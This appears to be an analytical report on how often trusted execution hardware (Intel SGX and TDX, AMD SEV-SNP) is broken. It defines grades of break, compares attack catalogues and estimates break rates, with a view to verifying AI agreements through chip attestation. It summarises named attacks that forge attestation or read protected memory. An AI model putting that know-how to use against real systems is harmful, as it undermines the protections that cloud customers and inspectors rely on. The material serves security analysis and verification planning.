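# How often trusted execution hardware is broken, how soon, and whether newer generations do better

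## What trusted execution hardware promises, and its generations so far

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is processor hardware that isolates code and data from all other software on the machine, including the owner's operating system. On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read and change the memory of every program it runs. On a rented cloud server, the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can do the same to every customer's memory. Encryption protects a customer's files on disk and on the network, but the processor has to work on decrypted data, which whoever controls the machine can then read. Chip makers built TEEs to prevent this. Intel has two, SGX and TDX, and AMD has one, SEV. Arm has a design called CCA, and Nvidia offers comparable protection for its data-centre GPUs, called confidential computing.

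Wilke's doctoral thesis, *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (2025), divides the protection into isolation, which keeps other software out while the program runs, and attestation, which lets a remote user check that the isolation is on. Inside the chip, data is unencrypted, and isolation relies on access checks that stop other software from reaching it. An engine in the memory controller encrypts the data before it leaves for the memory modules, so a thief who removes a module and reads it elsewhere gets only ciphertext.

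### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

An enclave, as in SGX, is a protected region that holds part of one application. The rest of the application stays outside and calls into the enclave at fixed entry points. An enclave cannot run an operating system, and at first developers had to rewrite their software to use enclaves. A confidential virtual machine, as in TDX and SEV-SNP (the current version of SEV), is a whole virtual machine protected from its host. The industry has shifted toward confidential virtual machines largely because customers can move existing servers into them with few changes.

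Confidential virtual machines are more convenient than enclaves, but they put far more code inside the protected area, and any of it may contain an exploitable bug. Li, Yang and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2024 survey of server TEEs, warn against ranking designs by code size, even though this difference seems to favour enclaves. Developers can build small operating systems for confidential virtual machines, and most vendors keep their own part of the code closed, so outsiders cannot measure it.

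Protecting more memory also meant weaker encryption. The first version of SGX gave every block of memory an authentication code and tied the codes together in a tree of hashes whose root never left the chip. This let the processor detect both altered data and old data put back in its place. According to Wilke, the tree required roughly a quarter more memory, and Intel capped the protected area at 256 MB for all enclaves together. Later SGX, SEV and TDX dropped the tree. They use a lighter cipher in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and they rely on access rules to stop an attacker from exploiting that. TDX can add a short authentication code to each block, but this doesn't protect against replay. The first version of SGX, the oldest design in the table below, therefore has the strongest memory encryption of the Intel and AMD products listed.

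### Why the owner counts as an attacker

A threat model is the vendor's statement of which attackers a product should resist. For a TEE, the main one is whoever runs the machine. In the technical primer *AMD SEV-SNP*, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) call this a worst-case specification rather than a judgment of any cloud company. A remote customer cannot tell whether an intruder has taken over the hypervisor or a privileged employee is dishonest. The design therefore assumes the attacker can do everything a hypervisor normally can. The attacker can choose which physical memory a virtual machine gets, pause the machine and copy its state, interrupt it at will, and control every device presented to it.

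Vendors do not promise protection against every attack. The owner can always shut the machine down, so no TEE guarantees that a program will keep running. Li and colleagues note that commercial threat models also typically exclude side channels, which are indirect traces, such as timing or cache use, from which an observer can infer secret data. AMD has added defences against several side channels but does not promise to stop them all.

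The promise is less clear for physical attacks. Many designs are meant to resist an attacker who can touch the machine, which is the main reason for memory encryption. But the SEV-SNP threat model excludes devices inserted on the memory bus, deliberate voltage faults and opening up the chip. In most clouds, the company that runs the hypervisor also controls physical access to the servers, so SEV-SNP customers must trust it not to carry out these attacks even though they don't trust its hypervisor. That may be reasonable for a bank renting servers from a firm with a reputation to lose, but it is much harder to defend when the owner has a strong reason to attack its own hardware.

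The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. The manufacturer supplies the circuits, the encryption engine, the firmware, and the microcode, which is updatable low-level code inside the processor that vendors use to repair many hardware flaws. SEV also depends on the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip that creates keys and signs reports. TDX depends on a software module that sits between the hypervisor and the protected machines. The rest of the TCB is the customer's own program, and vendors take no responsibility for bugs there. Users must also trust the vendor to guard its root keys and build the chips honestly. Asad and colleagues describe SEV-SNP as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one.

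### How attestation works

An owner could run a customer's program on an unprotected machine and claim it was protected. Attestation guards against this by having the hardware give a remote party a signed statement of what software it runs and at what patch level. Most TEEs follow a similar procedure, which in SEV-SNP goes as follows.

1. **Measurement.** The host loads the starting software one page of memory at a time, and the Secure Processor folds each page into a running hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes. With $H$ for the hash function SHA-384, and leaving aside a few special page types, each step computes

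$$D_{n+1} = H\big(D_n,\ H(\text{page contents}),\ \text{address},\ \text{page type},\ \text{permissions}\big)$$

The final measurement depends on what the host loaded, where and in what order, so changing one byte changes the measurement.

2. **Request.** The remote party, or verifier, sends a random number it has never used before. The software inside the TEE asks the Secure Processor for a report and supplies 64 bytes of its own to go into it. Those bytes usually hold a hash covering the random number and a public key that the software has just generated. The number shows that the report is fresh, and the key ties the report to one encrypted connection.

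3. **Signature.** The Secure Processor assembles a report of about one kilobyte with the measurement, the 64 bytes, the firmware versions and the platform's settings. It signs the report with the attestation key, which it derives from secrets fused into the chip at manufacture and from the firmware version. AMD vouches for that key through a chain of certificates that ends in AMD's root key.

4. **Remote check.** The verifier compares the root certificate with a copy it already holds, follows the chain down to the chip, checks that AMD has not revoked the key, and checks the signature. Then it reads the contents. The measurement must match the expected software, debugging must be off, and the firmware must not be older than the verifier allows. Only after that does the verifier send any secrets.

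A valid attestation report identifies the software present at launch. It does not show whether that software is any good, and it does not cover programs that the virtual machine loads later from disk or the network. The report can be trusted only while the attestation key stays secret, because anyone who extracts the key can sign a report that passes verification for a machine with no protection. Researchers have extracted such keys, or the secrets behind them, from both Intel and AMD hardware.

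When someone finds a flaw, the vendor starts a TCB recovery, in which it patches the platform and makes unpatched machines fail attestation. AMD supports this by deriving a new attestation key for each firmware version. An attacker who has stolen an old version's key cannot compute the next version's key from it. AMD needs time to publish certificates for the new keys, and until it does, a machine can run the new firmware while still signing with the old version's key. The attestation report therefore lists the running version and the signing version separately.

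Recovery fails if the attacker has the fused secrets, since those yield the key for every version. It also requires verifiers to raise the minimum version they accept, because an unpatched machine keeps producing valid signatures and passes attestation until they do.

### The generations and their dates

For measuring a security record, a generation is a processor family or TEE version with its own release date. The choice of date can change the result by a year or more, most clearly for TDX. Intel announced TDX in 2021. Intel (2023) launched the first processors with the feature, the 4th Gen Xeon family, on 10 January 2023, but according to Intel's support page, TDX came only on custom versions for select cloud providers. AIwire (2023) reported that by April Microsoft had a preview and Google was testing. Microsoft opened a public preview in December, and the machines reached the Azure portal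 on the 13th, according to its *Public preview* (2023). The next day, Intel (2023) launched the 5th Gen Xeon, which made TDX available to all server makers and cloud providers. Outside researchers could hardly have tested TDX before that month without a cloud provider's help.

SGX has a smaller version of the same problem. Intel's Skylake processors first went on sale without it. Intel (2015) told customers on 1 October that versions with SGX enabled should be available from 26 October, and that older stock would keep shipping until it ran out. The notice covers desktop Core chips and the small Xeon E3 server line. SGX reached mainstream two-socket servers only with the Ice Lake processors, which Intel launched on 6 April 2021 after shipping more than 200,000 in the first quarter (Intel, 2021). Intel dropped SGX from its client chips with the 12th Core generation and plans to end SGX altogether.

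AMD tends to publish a design well before selling processors that use it. Its white paper on SEV-SNP dates from January 2020, and the first processors with the feature came out in 2021. AMD's table of features by processor family has no sale dates, so the launch years below come from the trade site Wccftech.

AMD's documents are also inconsistent about which processors first supported SEV-ES, the version that added encryption of the processor's registers. The feature table lists it as new in the EPYC 7002 family of 2019, while *Using SEV with AMD EPYC Processors* (Gonzalez Villalobos and Hernandez, 2023), AMD's setup guide, lists it for the 7001 family of 2017 as well. The guide lists Linux support for SEV-ES only from version 5.10, released at the end of 2020, so neither year shows when customers could easily use it.

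| Generation | Announced | Launch or first sale | Cloud access, or what changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, Skylake client and Xeon E3 chips | Customer notice, 1 October 2015 | 26 October 2015 (forecast) | First enclaves; memory encryption that detects altered or replayed data |
| Intel SGX, 3rd Gen Xeon (Ice Lake) | Launch event, 6 April 2021 | First quarter of 2021 | Enclaves of up to 1 TB on two-socket servers |
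| Intel TDX, 4th Gen Xeon (Sapphire Rapids) | 2021 | 2023, custom chips for select cloud providers | Azure preview by April 2023, public preview in December 2023 |
| Intel TDX, 5th Gen Xeon (Emerald Rapids) | Launch event, 14 December 2023 | 14 December 2023 | Servers from early 2024, cloud services during 2024 |
| AMD SEV, EPYC 7001 (Zen 1) | 2016 | 2017 | A separate memory key for each virtual machine |
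| AMD SEV-ES, EPYC 7002 (Zen 2) | February 2017 | 2019 (2017 if counted from EPYC 7001) | Encrypted registers |
| AMD SEV-SNP, EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) | January 2020 | 2021 | Checks against tampering with memory |
| AMD SEV-SNP, EPYC 9004 (Zen 4) | – | 2022 | 256-bit memory encryption |
| AMD SEV-SNP, EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | – | 2024 | Option to hide ciphertext from the hypervisor; protected links to devices |
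| AMD SEV-SNP, EPYC 9006 (Zen 6) | July 2026 | Late 2026 | New defences against physical and side-channel attacks |
| Nvidia confidential computing, Hopper GPUs | 2022 | – | Nvidia's first GPUs with the feature |
| Nvidia confidential computing, Blackwell GPUs | 2024 | – | Second GPU generation with the feature |
| Arm CCA | 2021 | – | A design that other companies build into their chips |

Xeon 6, the family after Emerald Rapids, also supports TDX. The Nvidia and Arm rows give only announcement years, which should not be used as the starting point for measuring time to first break. Arm licenses its designs, so buyers get CCA when a licensee ships a chip that includes it. The EPYC 9006 row is so recent that an absence of known breaks would mean almost nothing yet. Digital Citizen's *AMD EPYC Venice Launches With Up to 256 Zen 6 Cores* gives late 2026 for the first standard shipments.

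This record matters to people designing ways to verify an international agreement on AI because several proposals would have AI chips attest to how their owners use them. Like a cloud customer today, the inspector would rely on hardware that someone else holds, in this case the inspected party. That party may have years alone with the machines, access to a state's laboratories, and a direct interest in forging reports. It also decides when to install patches. The inspector would have to worry about physical attacks, which AMD trusts the machine's host not to carry out. An agreement that relies on attestation therefore needs estimates of how soon someone will break a given chip and how long the inspector would keep accepting its reports afterwards.

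## Deciding what counts as a break and building the list

Any estimate of how soon someone will break a chip starts from a list of past breaks, and the length of that list depends heavily on what its compiler counts as a break. In the second week of November 2026, Intel and AMD issued more than 50 advisories covering over 200 vulnerabilities. These included critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, but also numerous AMD graphics bugs (Kovacs, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, 2026). In the same week, researchers made public two attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP, Mior and Skyfall (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026). Using different definitions, one compiler could add two entries for that week and another could add 200.

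In this report, a break is a published demonstration that a TEE fails to provide a protection its users rely on. This definition excludes bugs in graphics products and bugs that nobody has shown how to exploit. It leaves open what counts as a single break, how to grade it, and how to treat attacks that the vendor never promised to resist.

### The unit

The research paper is the easiest unit to count, because a paper normally reports a working attack on named hardware and anyone can look it up. But papers and flaws don't match one to one. Two teams independently found that software could disturb SGX computations by changing the processor's voltage, and published the finding as Plundervolt and V0LTpwn. Conversely, one paper, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), combines two attacks to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC 7003 chips.

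A CVE number identifies one vulnerability in a public catalogue that the whole industry uses. CVE numbers also cover flaws that vendors find themselves and never appear in a paper. However, the vendor often decides how many numbers to assign to a report. The year in a number can also differ from the year of publication. The two numbers for BreakFAST, another attack on SEV-SNP, begin with 2025, when the researchers told AMD about it, but they published only in May 2026.

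Vendors issue advisories to notify customers, so counting advisories gives a rough idea of how often an operator has to act. But vendors decide how to group vulnerabilities into advisories, and the November advisories averaged about four vulnerabilities each.

The root cause is the best unit for comparing designs, because ten papers about one mistake count once. It is also the hardest to apply, because much of the hardware is undocumented and people can reasonably disagree about where one mistake ends and the next begins. A workable test is to count two attacks as one break if a single repair would have stopped both, and as two if the vendor needed two repairs. This suits anyone who relies on attestation, since every new repair means another TCB recovery and another period in which unpatched machines may still pass attestation.

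### Four grades of break

The mildest kind of break reveals access patterns. The operating system manages an enclave's memory, so it can see which 4 KB pages the enclave touches, and attacks on the processor's cache narrow this to 64 bytes. The attacker learns which memory the program accesses but not the data stored there. This can be enough to steal a key if the key affects which instructions the program runs. *SGX.Fail* (van Schaik, Seto, Yurek and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on SGX, cites CopyCat, an attack that counts an enclave's instructions and can recover a signing key from a single run.

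A more serious break reads secrets directly from memory or registers. Van Schaik and colleagues did this to the Secret Network, a blockchain that used SGX to keep its transactions private. They registered a vulnerable server as an ordinary node and extracted a 32-byte seed. Every enclave on the network shared that seed, so breaking one machine was enough to decrypt the internal state of every contract.

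The next group is attacks that alter memory or execution. It includes the voltage attacks on SGX, which make the processor compute wrong results. It also includes Mior, which switched on debugging for a protected virtual machine (VM) and then used the chip's debug commands to read and write the VM's memory. According to The Hacker News, this worked in all 1,000 attempts.

Forged attestation is the most serious grade for anyone checking a machine remotely. The same survey team demonstrated the consequences on PowerDVD, a program that relied on SGX to protect the keys for high-definition discs. The survey's companion website, SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, describes how they used a known attack, Foreshadow, to extract the attestation keys from an unpatched Skylake processor. They could then sign their own reports and run the player's enclave code outside SGX. The online service that supplies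 disc keys accepted these reports as real and sent them the keys.

An attacker can also forge attestation without stealing a key. The Mior team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, and a genuine AMD chip then signed reports describing the harmless software. Both methods deceive the verifier, but a stolen key is worse because the attacker can forge reports without the chip.

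An attack can fall under more than one grade. Only a special Intel enclave can use SGX's attestation key, so an attack that can read the memory of any enclave can often get the key too. Foreshadow can therefore be used both to read secrets and to forge attestation. Whoever compiles the list can grade an attack by what its paper demonstrated or by what it would probably allow. The demonstrated grade is easier to check, but a cautious planner should also record the probable one.

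Vendors' severity scores, which run from 0 to 10 under a common industry formula, are a poor substitute for these grades. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives the flaw behind the Fabricked attack a score of 5.9 and mentions only a possible loss of integrity. But *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) reports reading and writing the victim's memory at will and forging attestation reports. One of the two flaws behind BreakFAST, which also forges attestation, scores 8.5. A list limited to flaws scoring above 7, for example, would include BreakFAST and leave out Fabricked.

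### Attacks outside the threat model

Users may rely on protections that a vendor disclaims. Judging a product only by what its vendor promised seems fair, but it can overlook those protections. For SEV-SNP, it would exclude most physical attacks and many side channels. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* covers attacks in which a malicious hypervisor spies on a virtual machine through features meant for sharing cache and memory bandwidth. AMD classes these attacks as out of scope, even though they need no physical access and SEV-SNP is supposed to protect virtual machines from a malicious hypervisor.

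Counting only the flaws that a vendor repairs can include one physical attack and omit another, even when the vendor considers both out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for an attack that uses a device on the memory bus, because physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access and also falls outside the threat model, but AMD released repairs for it in December 2025.

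For AI verification, attacks that vendors declare out of scope should stay on the list, because the inspected party can open the machines. They should be marked as out of scope, because otherwise a vendor that promises less would look worse in comparisons for attacks it had warned its customers about.

### The existing catalogues

Most published catalogues cover SGX. In *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX*, Nilsson, Bideh and Brorsson (2020) tried to collect every attack aimed at SGX they knew of. Fei and colleagues (2021) covered similar ground in *Security Vulnerabilities of SGX and Countermeasures* and added criteria for rating the risk of each attack. Both surveys are too old to be useful for TDX. A 2024 survey by Li and colleagues compares server TEEs and includes other vendors, but it is organised around design choices, which makes it better for explaining flaws than for counting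 them.

Cybernetica, an Estonian research company, has repeatedly revised its report on SGX and TDX, with an edition in 2025. The revisions keep the catalogue useful, but any total taken from it needs the edition's date. Van Schaik and colleagues wrote their catalogue from an enclave developer's viewpoint, so they record what each attack leaks and who has to fix it.

Newer sources exist for AMD, but none is a full catalogue. The ETH Zurich group behind Fabricked and Mior runs XCA, a website about its attacks. The site's overview page lists only Fabricked and BreakFAST, while other pages present two more attacks, so even the group's own list is out of date. A primer by Asad and colleagues cites several of AMD's security briefs alongside attack papers from 2021 and 2024. It helps in matching papers to advisories, but its purpose is to explain SEV-SNP.

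| Catalogue | Scope | Cut-off | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson and colleagues | SGX | 2020 | Published attacks in seven categories |
| Fei and colleagues | SGX | 2021 | Published attacks by type of vulnerability, with risk ratings |
| Li and colleagues | Server TEEs from several vendors | 2024 | Design choices and their weaknesses |
| Van Schaik and colleagues | SGX | 2023, the year of the latest attack in its table by processor | Attack techniques; one row can cover several papers |
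| Cybernetica | SGX and TDX | 2025 edition | Vulnerabilities and their remedies; the total depends on the edition |
| Intel and AMD advisories | All products | Continuous | CVE numbers, in bundles the vendor chooses |
| XCA | Attacks on the internal network of AMD chips | 2026 | One page per attack |

Adding these totals would count the best-known attacks several times, because the SGX surveys cover mostly the same papers and many of the same flaws also appear in Intel's advisories. A better method is to start with one catalogue, add only what it is missing, and use CVE numbers, where they exist, to catch repeats.

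### One SGX catalogue, several totals

The main table in *SGX.Fail* has 29 rows, each for an attack or a group of similar attacks. Thirteen need a fix from Intel, in microcode or in a later chip. Another 15 need a fix from the application developer, and *SGX.Fail* assigns the remaining one, MicroScope, to neither.

Twelve rows, including MicroScope, cover attacks that infer access patterns. Three involve ordinary programming bugs inside the enclave, and two involve code that leaks data when the processor mispredicts what to run next. Eight cover attacks that leak enclave data directly. The remaining four cover attacks that use voltage, power readings or changes in clock frequency.

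The developer's 15 rows are the hardest to classify. SGX's threat model excludes bugs in the customer's own code, so the three rows on programming errors are weak evidence against the hardware. But the access-pattern attacks work because Intel left the operating system in charge of the enclave's memory. Developers can prevent them by writing constant-time code, whose path and memory accesses never depend on a secret. Van Schaik and colleagues note that such code exists mainly for specific cryptographic operations and that general programs need slower, more elaborate methods. A small program written by experts to check AI chips could probably avoid most of these leaks, but an ordinary server application moved into a TEE probably could not.

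A second table in the survey tracks 12 of the 13 Intel rows across eight processor families. It leaves out an attack on 32-bit enclaves that the main table lists as already mitigated. Two of the 12 are outside SGX's threat model: VoltPillager, which manipulates the voltage from outside the processor, and a group of attacks based on frequency throttling. Excluding those two leaves ten. The survey therefore supports any of the following totals.

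| What the compiler counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Separate papers and notices cited in the main table | About 46 |
| Rows in the main table | 29 |
| Rows that need a fix from Intel | 13 |
| Rows that the survey tracks by processor family | 12 |
| Tracked rows within the SGX threat model | 10 |
| Pairs of an in-scope attack and a processor family it affects | 56 |

The 46 works and the 29 rows don't match one to one. One row on cache attacks cites six papers, and a single paper on memory side channels appears in three rows. The figure of 56 counts how many times some family of processors needed attention. It grows whenever Intel sells more families with the same flaw, so it is a bad measure of how often researchers discover something new.

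For a verifier who controls the software but has to trust the chip, 13 is the most useful starting figure. It includes VoltPillager, an attack that a machine's owner could carry out, and excludes mistakes that a careful developer can avoid. For judging whether Intel kept its promises, 10 is a better starting figure.

### Four AMD attacks, counted three ways

Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior all tamper with the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD chip. XCA attributes these attacks to a conflict between two assumptions. AMD still trusts the start-up firmware and the hypervisor to configure this network, as on an ordinary server, but SEV-SNP treats both as hostile.

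Fabricked, Staleus, BreakFAST and Mior each have their own paper, so counting by paper gives four attacks. AMD assigned one CVE number to Fabricked, one to Staleus and two to BreakFAST, so counting by CVE number also gives four, but without Mior. Any CVE number for Mior would add to that total.

Root causes are less clear. XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026) names two for that attack: AMD's Secure Processor uses its special privileges even when it doesn't need them, and the hypervisor can corrupt the routing of data. But XCA's *Staleus* (2026) counts only one for BreakFAST, distinct from those of Fabricked and Staleus. AMD's May bulletin (2026) instead gives the same weakness for both BreakFAST numbers, a missing lock on certain hardware registers. AMD attributes Fabricked to a missing lock check in the Secure Processor's firmware.

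| Rule | Fabricked | BreakFAST | Staleus | Mior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| CVE number | 1 | 2 | 1 | – | 4 without Mior |
| Immediate cause, according to the researchers | 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 or 5 |
| Underlying design flaw | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | 1 |

The repair test supports counting four breaks. XCA's *Mior* (2026) says its attack is unrelated to Fabricked or the fix for Fabricked, and the attack also worked on firmware from before that fix. But the paper also describes the attack as corrupting the routing "yet again", which supports treating the family as one design flaw. Customers had to worry about several repairs, but an engineer comparing SEV-SNP with TDX should probably count one serious mistake and note that it had several consequences.

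Once the researchers had learned how the Infinity Fabric worked, they could look for further attacks on it with much less effort. Breaks therefore tend to arrive in clusters, and a forecast that treats each as an independent event will be too confident. Which breaks form a cluster depends on the feature used to group them. Fabricked and Mior both corrupt the table that records who owns each page of memory, as did RMPocalypse, a 2025 attack by some of the same researchers. BreakFAST belongs with Fabricked and Mior if the common feature is the chip's network, but not if it is that table.

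### Variants, renamed attacks and flaws without names

Skyfall is harder to classify than the Infinity Fabric attacks because it builds on earlier flaws. In July 2025 AMD disclosed flaws called Transient Scheduler Attacks, which leak data through the timing of instructions. *SKYFALL* combines gaps in the fixes for those flaws with a new finding about how the processor looks up data in its cache. The researchers used it to recover register values and a disk-encryption key from a protected virtual machine. AMD gave it a new CVE number and lists new microcode for it, so it counts as a separate break under the repair test. Someone counting only design mistakes could reasonably include it in the 2025 entry.

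AMD has resisted treating some other reports as new. PowerHooK extracts parts of an encryption key by measuring power use while the processor repeats the victim's code. AMD calls this another way to exploit known vulnerabilities. GhostFetch uses prefetchers, circuits that load data the processor is likely to need soon, to learn about a virtual machine's memory accesses. AMD's *Prefetcher Side Channel Attack* replies that AMD had already disclosed all the prefetchers the researchers found. That is a weak reason to leave GhostFetch off the list, because disclosing that a prefetcher exists doesn't warn users that it leaks information.

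The count should not depend on whether researchers call a result new or vendors call it old, because each side benefits from its own label. If an attack needs no new fix but gives the attacker more than the original did, as PowerHook may, the list can keep it under the older entry and raise that entry's grade from the date of the later paper.

A simpler error is to enter the same flaw twice under different names, which can easily happen to someone who collects attack names from the press and bulletin titles from AMD. AMD's bulletin on Staleus is titled *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, and its bulletin on Fabricked has an equally plain title. AMD abbreviates its Secure Processor as ASP, while the researchers use an older name, Platform Security Processor, or PSP.

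Other flaws have no attack name and are easy to miss. In February, AMD (2026) listed one, CVE-2025-29939, that could let a privileged attacker write to the memory-ownership table while SEV-SNP starts up. This could compromise both confidentiality and integrity, which sounds much like Mior. *SGX.Fail* includes another unnamed flaw under Intel's advisory number, SA-00219. It let the graphics processor read the first eight bytes of each 64-byte block of enclave memory.

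A strict definition excludes flaws that the vendor has acknowledged but nobody has publicly demonstrated. Excluding them makes the list easier to verify but probably understates the danger, because a capable attacker can study the vendor's bulletin and patch. The best compromise is to list these flaws separately and move them to the main list if a demonstration appears.

### When the list is empty

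A product with no published breaks may be secure, or researchers may not have examined it closely. Suppose it has $F$ exploitable flaws, and each has an independent chance $p$ of being found and published by a certain date. The chance of a clean record is

$$P(\text{no published breaks}) = (1-p)^F$$

If hardware has five flaws and each has a 10% chance of being found, there is a 59% chance that none is found. If more researchers join and the chance of finding each flaw rises to 50%, the chance that none is found falls to about 3%, even though the hardware is no worse. Flaws tend to come in clusters, so the true chance that none is found is probably higher than this formula gives.

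The AMD attacks show that researchers have not searched all vendors' chips equally. *BreakFAST* says that Intel and Arm have comparable internal networks and secondary processors, which researchers have not fully studied for this kind of flaw. The lack of a similar attack on TDX is therefore weak evidence that TDX is safer. Access to hardware also affects which chips get tested. The *SGX.Fail* team could buy cheap PCs with vulnerable SGX chips, while the first TDX processors went only to selected cloud companies. The Mior team tested one Zen 5 chip and left out Zen 3 and Zen 4 because it had no setup that let it change their start-up firmware, but it considers both potentially affected.

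A table of attacks by processor should distinguish chips that researchers attacked without success, chips that the vendor declares unaffected, and chips that nobody has tested. A blank or a cross can mean any of the three, but only a failed attack is direct evidence of resistance. Researchers seldom publish failed attacks, so this evidence is scarce even for well-studied products.

The list can't include breaks that were kept secret. SGX.Fail warns that nobody can be certain whether someone had used the attack on the Secret Network before it was reported. An intelligence agency that broke a chip would have good reason to keep quiet. A product's first break may therefore have come earlier than its first published break, but not later.

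## How often new breaks appear

Between 2018 and 2023, researchers published about two attacks a year on SGX that enclave developers could not fix themselves. That figure comes from a table in *SGX.Fail* that tracks 12 attacks across eight processor families: one from 2018, three each from 2019 and 2020, one from 2021, three from 2022 and one from 2023.

### The SGX rate and its uncertainty

Twelve attacks in six years average two a year, but a total this small could easily have been higher or lower by luck. A Poisson model gives a rough idea of how much. It treats attacks as independent events that arrive at a constant average rate. The 95% interval then runs from the lowest expected total that makes 12 or more attacks plausible to the highest that makes 12 or fewer plausible. With $X$ for the six-year total and $\mu$ for its expected value, the two ends satisfy

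$$P(X \ge 12 \mid \mu_{\text{low}}) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le 12 \mid \mu_{\text{high}}) = 0.025$$

The solutions are about 6.2 and 21.0. Dividing them by six years gives a rate between 1.0 and 3.5 attacks a year. At two a year, the chance of a year with no new attack is $e^{-2}$, or 14%. That chance is 36% at the low end of the interval and 3% at the high end.

Starting the count in the year of the first attack raises the estimate. Counting from October 2015, when SGX chips went on sale, gives about 1.5 attacks a year. Leaving out the two attacks outside Intel's threat model but keeping the six-year period gives 1.7, with an interval of 0.8 to 3.1. So "about two" is reasonable for SGX, but a planner shouldn't put much weight on the difference between 1.5 and 2.5.

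### The list extended to December 2026

The table below adds 22 later entries, covering SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, to the survey's 12 attacks. Each row represents roughly one repair and shows the highest grade anyone has publicly demonstrated. "Physical" means that the attacker must touch the machine or its memory modules at least once. Dates are publication dates, and the survey gives only years.

| Public | Attack | Target | Grade | Access |
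|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Foreshadow | SGX | Forged attestation | Software |
| 2019 | SA-00219 | SGX | Reads secrets | Software |
| 2019 | MDS (RIDL, ZombieLoad, Fallout) | SGX | Reads secrets | Software |
| 2019 | Plundervolt, V0LTpwn | SGX | Alters execution | Software |
| 2020 | CacheOut (with SGAxe) | SGX | Forged attestation | Software |
| 2020 | Crosstalk | SGX | Reads secrets | Software |
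| 2020 | PLATYPUS | SGX | Reads secrets | Software |
| 2021 | VoltPillager | SGX | Alters execution | Physical |
| 2022 | MMIO Stale Data | SGX | Reads secrets | Software |
| 2022 | ÆPIC Leak | SGX | Reads secrets | Software |
| 2022 | Frequency throttling | SGX | Reads secrets | Software |
| 2023 | Downfall | SGX | Reads secrets | Software |
| 2023 | CacheWarp | SEV-SNP | Alters execution | Software |
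| April 2024 | Heckler | SEV-SNP, TDX | Alters execution | Software |
| April 2024 | WeSee | SEV-SNP | Alters memory | Software |
| 8 October 2024 | TDXdown | TDX | Access patterns | Software |
| December 2024 | BadRAM | SEV-SNP | Forged attestation | Physical |
| February 2025 | Microcode signature flaw | SEV-SNP | Alters execution | Software |
| August 2025 | TDXploit | TDX | Access patterns | Software |
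| By October 2025 | Heracles, Relocate-Vote | SEV-SNP | Reads secrets | Software |
| October 2025 | Battering RAM | SGX, SEV-SNP | Forged attestation | Physical |
| October 2025 | WireTap | SGX | Forged attestation | Physical |
| October 2025 | RMPocalypse | SEV-SNP | Forged attestation | Software |
| 28 October 2025 | TEE.fail | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Forged attestation | Physical |
| 15 January 2026 | StackWarp | SEV-SNP | Alters execution | Software |
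| 10 February 2026 | Five flaws from Google's TDX review | TDX | Alters memory | Software |
| 2 April 2026 | TDXRay | TDX | Access patterns | Software |
| April 2026 | Fabricked | SEV-SNP | Forged attestation | Software |
| 12 May 2026 | BreakFAST | SEV-SNP | Forged attestation | Software |
| May 2026 | MilanLaunchy with BadFuse | SEV-SNP | Forged attestation | Software |
| August 2026 | Staleus | SEV-SNP | Alters memory | Software |
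| September 2026 | DDRop | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Forged attestation | Physical |
| November 2026 | Mior | SEV-SNP | Forged attestation | Software |
| November 2026 | Skyfall | SEV-SNP | Reads secrets | Software |

A few rows required judgment about which vulnerabilities to group together. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reported five vulnerabilities, one of which let a host take over a protected machine completely. These share a row because Intel repaired all five in one round of updates and planned a single TCB recovery. Heracles and Relocate-Vote share a row because The Hacker News (2025) reported AMD's fixes for both together.

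Mior is also hard to classify. XCA calls it software-only, but The Hacker News notes that it needs control of the server's BIOS and a plug-in device such as a graphics card. Mior counts as software here because a host could use a card that is already in the server.

The table leaves out flaws described only in vendors' advisories. It also omits GhostFetch and PowerHooK, to which AMD responded without a new fix, and Mark Ermolov's March 2026 extraction of an SGX root key from Gemini Lake, a low-power Intel chip outside the survey's eight families. Including these attacks would raise the recent counts, so the figures below are more likely too low than too high.

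| Year | All entries | Software | Physical | SGX | TDX | SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 2019 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | – | – |
| 2020 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | – | – |
| 2021 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 2022 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | – | – |
| 2023 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 2025 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2026, to early December | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 |

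An attack on several products appears in each product's column but only once in the total. Dashes mean that nobody was counting. For example, the SEV-SNP column omits attacks published in 2021 and 2022.

### Whether the rate is rising

The table has 21 entries from January 2024 to early December 2026, or about seven a year, with a Poisson interval of 4.4 to 11. That is more than three times the SGX rate. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large, but most of it arises because the later count covers three products and the SGX count covers only one. The later count also includes access-pattern attacks on TDX, a type that the SGX count excludes.

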